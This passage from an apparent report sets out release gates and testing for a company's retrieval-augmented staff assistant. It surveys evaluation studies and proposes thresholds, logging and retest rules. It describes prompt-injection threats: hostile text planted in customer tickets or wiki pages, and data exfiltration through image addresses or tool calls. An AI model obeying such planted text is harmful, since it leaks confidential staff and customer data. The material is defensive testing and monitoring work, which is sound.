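Both judges are old, and a current model would probably score higher. The variation between subjects is a more lasting concern, because a firm can't assume that a judge that works on finance questions will work on boiler manuals. No one validated the complete gate on client data, which is confidential. The evidence for AGO is one test of the judge and one simulation of the statistics.

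AGO's own rule requires testing a judge on each new subject before its scores may block a release. The consultants collect at least 100 examples, have two people label each one independently, and compare the judge's scores with the labels. They must repeat the test if they replace the judge or its vendor updates it.

Automated judges may be even less reliable on attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges did only slightly better than chance on adversarial tests, measured against 6,442 human-checked samples. The heating firm's planted codes and phone numbers mostly avoid this problem in tests for leaks and injections, but people still need to read answers that might paraphrase a diagnosis.

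### RAGWarrant and the LLM Readiness Harness

Krueger, Krause and Pocquette (2026), in *RAGWarrant*, start from a different worry, that a firm will release a cheaper or faster version without noticing that its answers are worse. Their gate promotes a new version only if it passes every hard requirement and

L(quality change) ≥ −δ and [U(cost change) < 0 or U(delay change) < 0]

L and U are the lower and upper ends of the confidence interval, and δ is the largest quality loss the firm has agreed in advance to accept. Savings cannot make up for failing a hard requirement, for example by leaking data or lacking records of where the evidence came from.

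On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, one new version reduced the cost and the number of searches. RAGWarrant rejected it because its quality score fell by 0.041, more than the agreed margin. In another test, a safeguard passed validation but then risked a loss of quality on three of four new portions of the data. RAGWarrant labels each result by the kind of test that produced it and does not count a development test as a final one. The heating firm needs the same rule for questions its developers have already used to adjust the filters.

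Taken literally, the formula would rule out a security fix that made answers slightly slower, because the fix would improve neither cost nor delay. A firm would have to add lower risk as another reason to promote a version. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that caution also has a drawback. In a set of cases they assembled, the cautious selection rules held back 66% and let no loss of quality through, while choosing by cost alone let it through in 25%. They did not measure how many of the rejected versions would have been worth having.

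The word "block" also means different things in the two gates. In AGO it means that the test found a serious failure, but in RAGWarrant it means that nobody can safely judge the evidence. A firm that buys one of these products should check what each label means before using it to control releases automatically.

Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, combines the results into one weighted score:

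R = Σ wᵢmᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here mᵢ is a measurement, such as how closely answers follow their sources, and wᵢ is its weight. Both sums include only the measurements that are present. With the harness's risk-first weights, following the sources counts for 0.20 of the total. If an assistant scores 0.4 on that and 0.9 on everything else, R is 0.80. If that measurement fails to run, R rises to 0.90. The harness lists the missing measurement next to the score, but a manager comparing only the two scores would see an improvement, whereas AGO would send the case to a person.

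The harness treats a policy violation as a hard failure. In tests on support tickets, it rejected all four deliberately worsened prompts. With the two that lacked important safety rules, no ticket passed the policy check. The unaltered prompt also failed the check on about 3% of one set of tickets and 7% of the other, so these tests are better evidence that the harness detects deterioration than that a promoted version follows the rules.

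### What NIST and NVIDIA did in practice

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) built a RAG chatbot to help its staff find cybersecurity guidance. The chatbot ran on the centre's own computers, and only trusted users on the internal network could reach it (Booth, Grayson and colleagues, *Developing the NCCoE Chatbot*, 2025). It searched only NIST's own publications, so it had no confidential documents to leak and read no tickets from strangers.

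Its testing was modest. The team picked and revised about 100 questions and answers from a larger set that a language model had written, then had an automated judge grade the chatbot's responses. People checked a very small part of the grading, and their grades had a correlation of 0.79 with the judge's. But the judge often gave 0.2 to an empty answer, and Booth and colleagues concluded that it could not replace careful human assessment. The team had not yet rigorously tested the defences against injection, improved the logging or done the evaluation needed before any public release. NCCoE's project page still describes the chatbot as an internal tool.

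This was a sensible order of work for a chatbot with such limited reach. The heating firm could not cite NIST to justify the same order, because its assistant would read customers' tickets and personnel files.

NVIDIA's chatbots were closer to that situation. *FACTS About Building Retrieval Augmented Generation-based Chatbots* (Akkiraju, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes three, one of which searched about 500 million internal documents. NVIDIA chose search software that respected existing permissions. It also classified documents by sensitivity and kept the sensitive ones away from the chatbots, because better search makes a badly protected file easier to find. The developers first put many safeguards in the model's instructions, then moved them into separate software after finding that some models did not follow the instructions consistently.

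Akkiraju and colleagues recommend running a full set of tests after every change to the prompt, and were preparing attack tests with NVIDIA's security team for each major version. They give no failure rate that would have stopped a launch. Both accounts help in deciding what to restrict, but much less in deciding what failure rate should block a release.

### Should one failure stop the release?

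A veto, under which one failure stops the release, is easy to understand and hard to argue with in a meeting. But it rewards a small test. Suppose a weak version fails in 2% of cases and a strong one in 0.1%, and each must pass every case:

| Test cases | Chance that the weak version passes | Chance that the strong version passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 98% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 74% |
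| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 37% |

If a single failed test blocks release, a team under pressure to launch is more likely to pass by running only 20 cases. A careful team that runs 1,000 will usually find at least one failure and have to hold back a version that is quite good.

A real system shows the same pattern. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) followed a marketing assistant through 38 test runs in four weeks. To pass the gate, the assistant had to pass at least 95% of the safety tests. It scored 96% to 98% in 36 runs and 100% in the other two, which were the shortest, with 13 tests in all. Under a veto, where any failed safety test blocks release, only those two runs would have passed.

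The gate promoted 36 of the 38 runs, and 34 of those 36 included known safety failures. It rejected the other two because the assistant had cited a source in only half of the answers that needed one. When Maiorano removed the safety requirement from the calculation, no decision changed.

Tolerating a failure rate means releasing a system with faults its developers have already seen. This may be acceptable for clumsy refusals, but much less so for an attack that anyone could repeat. A failure rate also gives every failure equal weight, so a leaked diagnosis counts the same as an impolite answer.

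A veto is suitable for permission failures because ordinary software enforces permissions. If the search returns a chunk of a personnel file to a warehouse worker, somebody can find and correct the missing label or faulty line of code. The firm has no reason to accept a leak in 1% of cases when it can remove the cause. The size of the test has to be fixed beforehand, though, or a firm will again be more likely to pass if it tests less.

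Prompt injection is different because no known change makes a language model follow its operator's instructions every time. If a single successful injection were enough to block release, either the assistant would never be released or the testers would be encouraged to give up early. The firm needs a test large enough to establish an upper bound on the failure rate, along with limits on the harm that a successful attack can do.

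Testers can strictly test the limits that the surrounding software places on the model. They replace the model with a short script that does whatever an attacker would want, such as writing a diagnosis into an image address or calling the email tool. The software should stop every attempt. Because the script always attempts the attack, the result doesn't depend on how resistant the current model is, and any request that gets out reveals a specific fault for the developers to fix.

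### A release table for the staff assistant

The thresholds below are illustrative. They come from no standard, and another firm could reasonably choose different ones.

| Condition | Evidence | Pass rule | Owner | Response to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody receives text they may not read | 50 decoy documents per source, tested under every role; log of retrieved chunks | No forbidden chunk; at least 95% of permitted decoys found | HR for personnel files, IT for the rest | Keep that source out; fix the cause and test with new decoys |
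| Data cannot leave, even if the model obeys an attacker | Script that tries images, links, files and tool calls; an hour's log from a test server | No outside request and no unauthorised action | IT security | Remove the feature that let the data out |
| Planted text rarely leads to a harmful answer | 300 distinct attacks through tickets and wiki pages, then 2,000 adaptive attempts | At most one harmful answer among the 300; no adaptive success left unfixed | IT security | Keep tickets out of the index |
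| Account and phone numbers come only from the page that finance controls | 100 questions, with false numbers planted elsewhere | No number from another source | Finance | Assistant gives no such numbers |
| Answers to HR omit medical details | 100 questions about decoy files; two officers read each answer | No medical detail | HR | Take medical notes out of the index |
| Ordinary answers are useful | 300 everyday questions, including some about repair manuals | At least 85% correct; at most 5% wrongly refused | Head of support | Adjust the system, then repeat every test the change could affect |
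| The firm can stop the assistant quickly | Timed drill: delete a ticket, switch off a source, restore the last version | 30 minutes for each | IT operations | Postpone the launch |

If only one of 300 answers is harmful, the upper bound stays below 2%, provided the attacks are distinct. Adaptive attempts have a separate rule because they can't be treated as a random sample. If an adaptive attempt succeeds, the developers fix the weakness and the testers attack it again in new ways.

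AGO's treatment of missing evidence applies to every row. If the retrieval log stops after 120 of 200 questions, the permission test has not passed, even if the first 120 showed no failures.

The owner is the person whose department would suffer from a failure, and should not be the developer who wants to launch. An owner may have good reason to accept a slightly low score for usefulness, but the exception should be in writing, with a name and an end date. There should be no exceptions for the permission and outbound rows, because the firm can leave out the source or feature that failed and release the rest.

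### Releasing one source at a time

A cautious firm might begin with a trial for ten trusted employees. This limits who can read the answers, but not who can write to the index. If the assistant searches support tickets, any customer can plant text in the index from the first day.

Adding the sources in stages is safer. The firm could start with the repair manuals and wiki pages that somebody has reviewed, and open the assistant to a few departments. It could then add the rest of the wiki, followed by tickets that only support staff can see. Personnel files would come last, in a separate index for HR officers, if the earlier stages justify including them. Each source has to meet its own conditions before the firm adds it.

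A trial without complaints is much better evidence that the chatbot is useful than that it is secure. Colleagues will soon report a wrong or slow answer, but they are unlikely to spend much time attacking their employer's chatbot. The firm should therefore run the planned attacks before each stage, even if nobody complained during the previous one.

### What to log, and how to go back

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that developers should expect security failures after launch and prepare to investigate them. Theirs is a position paper and reports no test of the monitoring it proposes, but it gives a detailed list of records to keep. For the staff assistant, the most useful are:

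- the user, the time and the identifiers of the retrieved chunks
- each decision by the permission filter
- every addition to the index, with its source and author
- tool calls and outside requests
- the versions of the model, instructions, filters and index in use

Some patterns in these records should trigger an alarm. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for a document that keeps appearing in the results of unrelated questions, as the long email in EchoLeak was designed to do. They also propose placing unique strings in one user's context and searching other users' answers for them. The heating firm could leave a few decoy personnel files in place after the launch for this purpose, since no legitimate answer would contain their codes.

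The logs themselves can leak sensitive data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that books a flight correctly while its monitoring software stores the customer's card number in plain text. The firm should restrict access to the logs as tightly as to the files they describe.

When an alarm turns out to be real, the first step is to limit the damage. Switching off one source or tool is usually enough and leaves the rest of the assistant running. The firm can then restore an earlier version of the software and instructions, but to do so safely it needs to rebuild the index from the current documents with the current permissions. Last week's index may contain a hostile ticket that somebody has since deleted, or permissions that HR has since withdrawn.

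The firm may be unable to restore a rented model if the vendor has withdrawn it. It should therefore keep a fallback it controls, such as a search page that lists documents without generating answers.

### Changes that require a retest

A test result applies only to the version the firm tested. In tests with the readiness harness, using the same prompt and financial documents, gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.777 for following its sources and the newer gpt-5.2 scored 0.387. Maiorano suspects that the newer model paraphrased more freely and that the automated measure penalised this. No person checked the answers, so the lower score may partly reflect a flaw in the measure, but a firm that upgraded without testing would not have seen the drop at all.

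| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | All tests of answers and injection |
| Language model, including an update by the vendor | All tests of answers and injection |
| Embedding model, chunk size or number of chunks | Retrieval of planted text, permissions, usefulness |
| New document source, or new people who can write to an old one | Permissions and injection for that source |
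| Role, permission rule or staff directory | Permissions under every role |
| New tool, file type or way of displaying answers | Outbound test and injection |
| Automated judge | Comparison with human labels |
| Newly published attack | Injection, with that attack added |

A vendor may update a hosted model without notice, leaving the firm unaware that it needs to retest. The contract should therefore require the vendor to keep the version fixed or warn the firm of changes. Zhang and colleagues also recommend recording a fingerprint of each outside service. The firm could do this roughly by sending the same 50 questions every night and checking for a sudden change in the answers.

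The corpus changes every time a customer sends an email, and nobody can rerun 2,000 attacks for each ticket. A short automatic test can run every night, using questions about the decoys under each role and a few known injections on the separate test copy. The full test can run on a schedule, perhaps every three months, and also after any of the changes in the table. Maiorano's team added newly discovered failures to its questions, and the main set grew from 59 to 133 over four weeks. Success on ordinary tasks fell slightly over the same period, which Maiorano attributes to harder questions. The firm should also keep some of the old questions unchanged and report their results separately, so that it can tell whether the test has become harder or the assistant has become worse.
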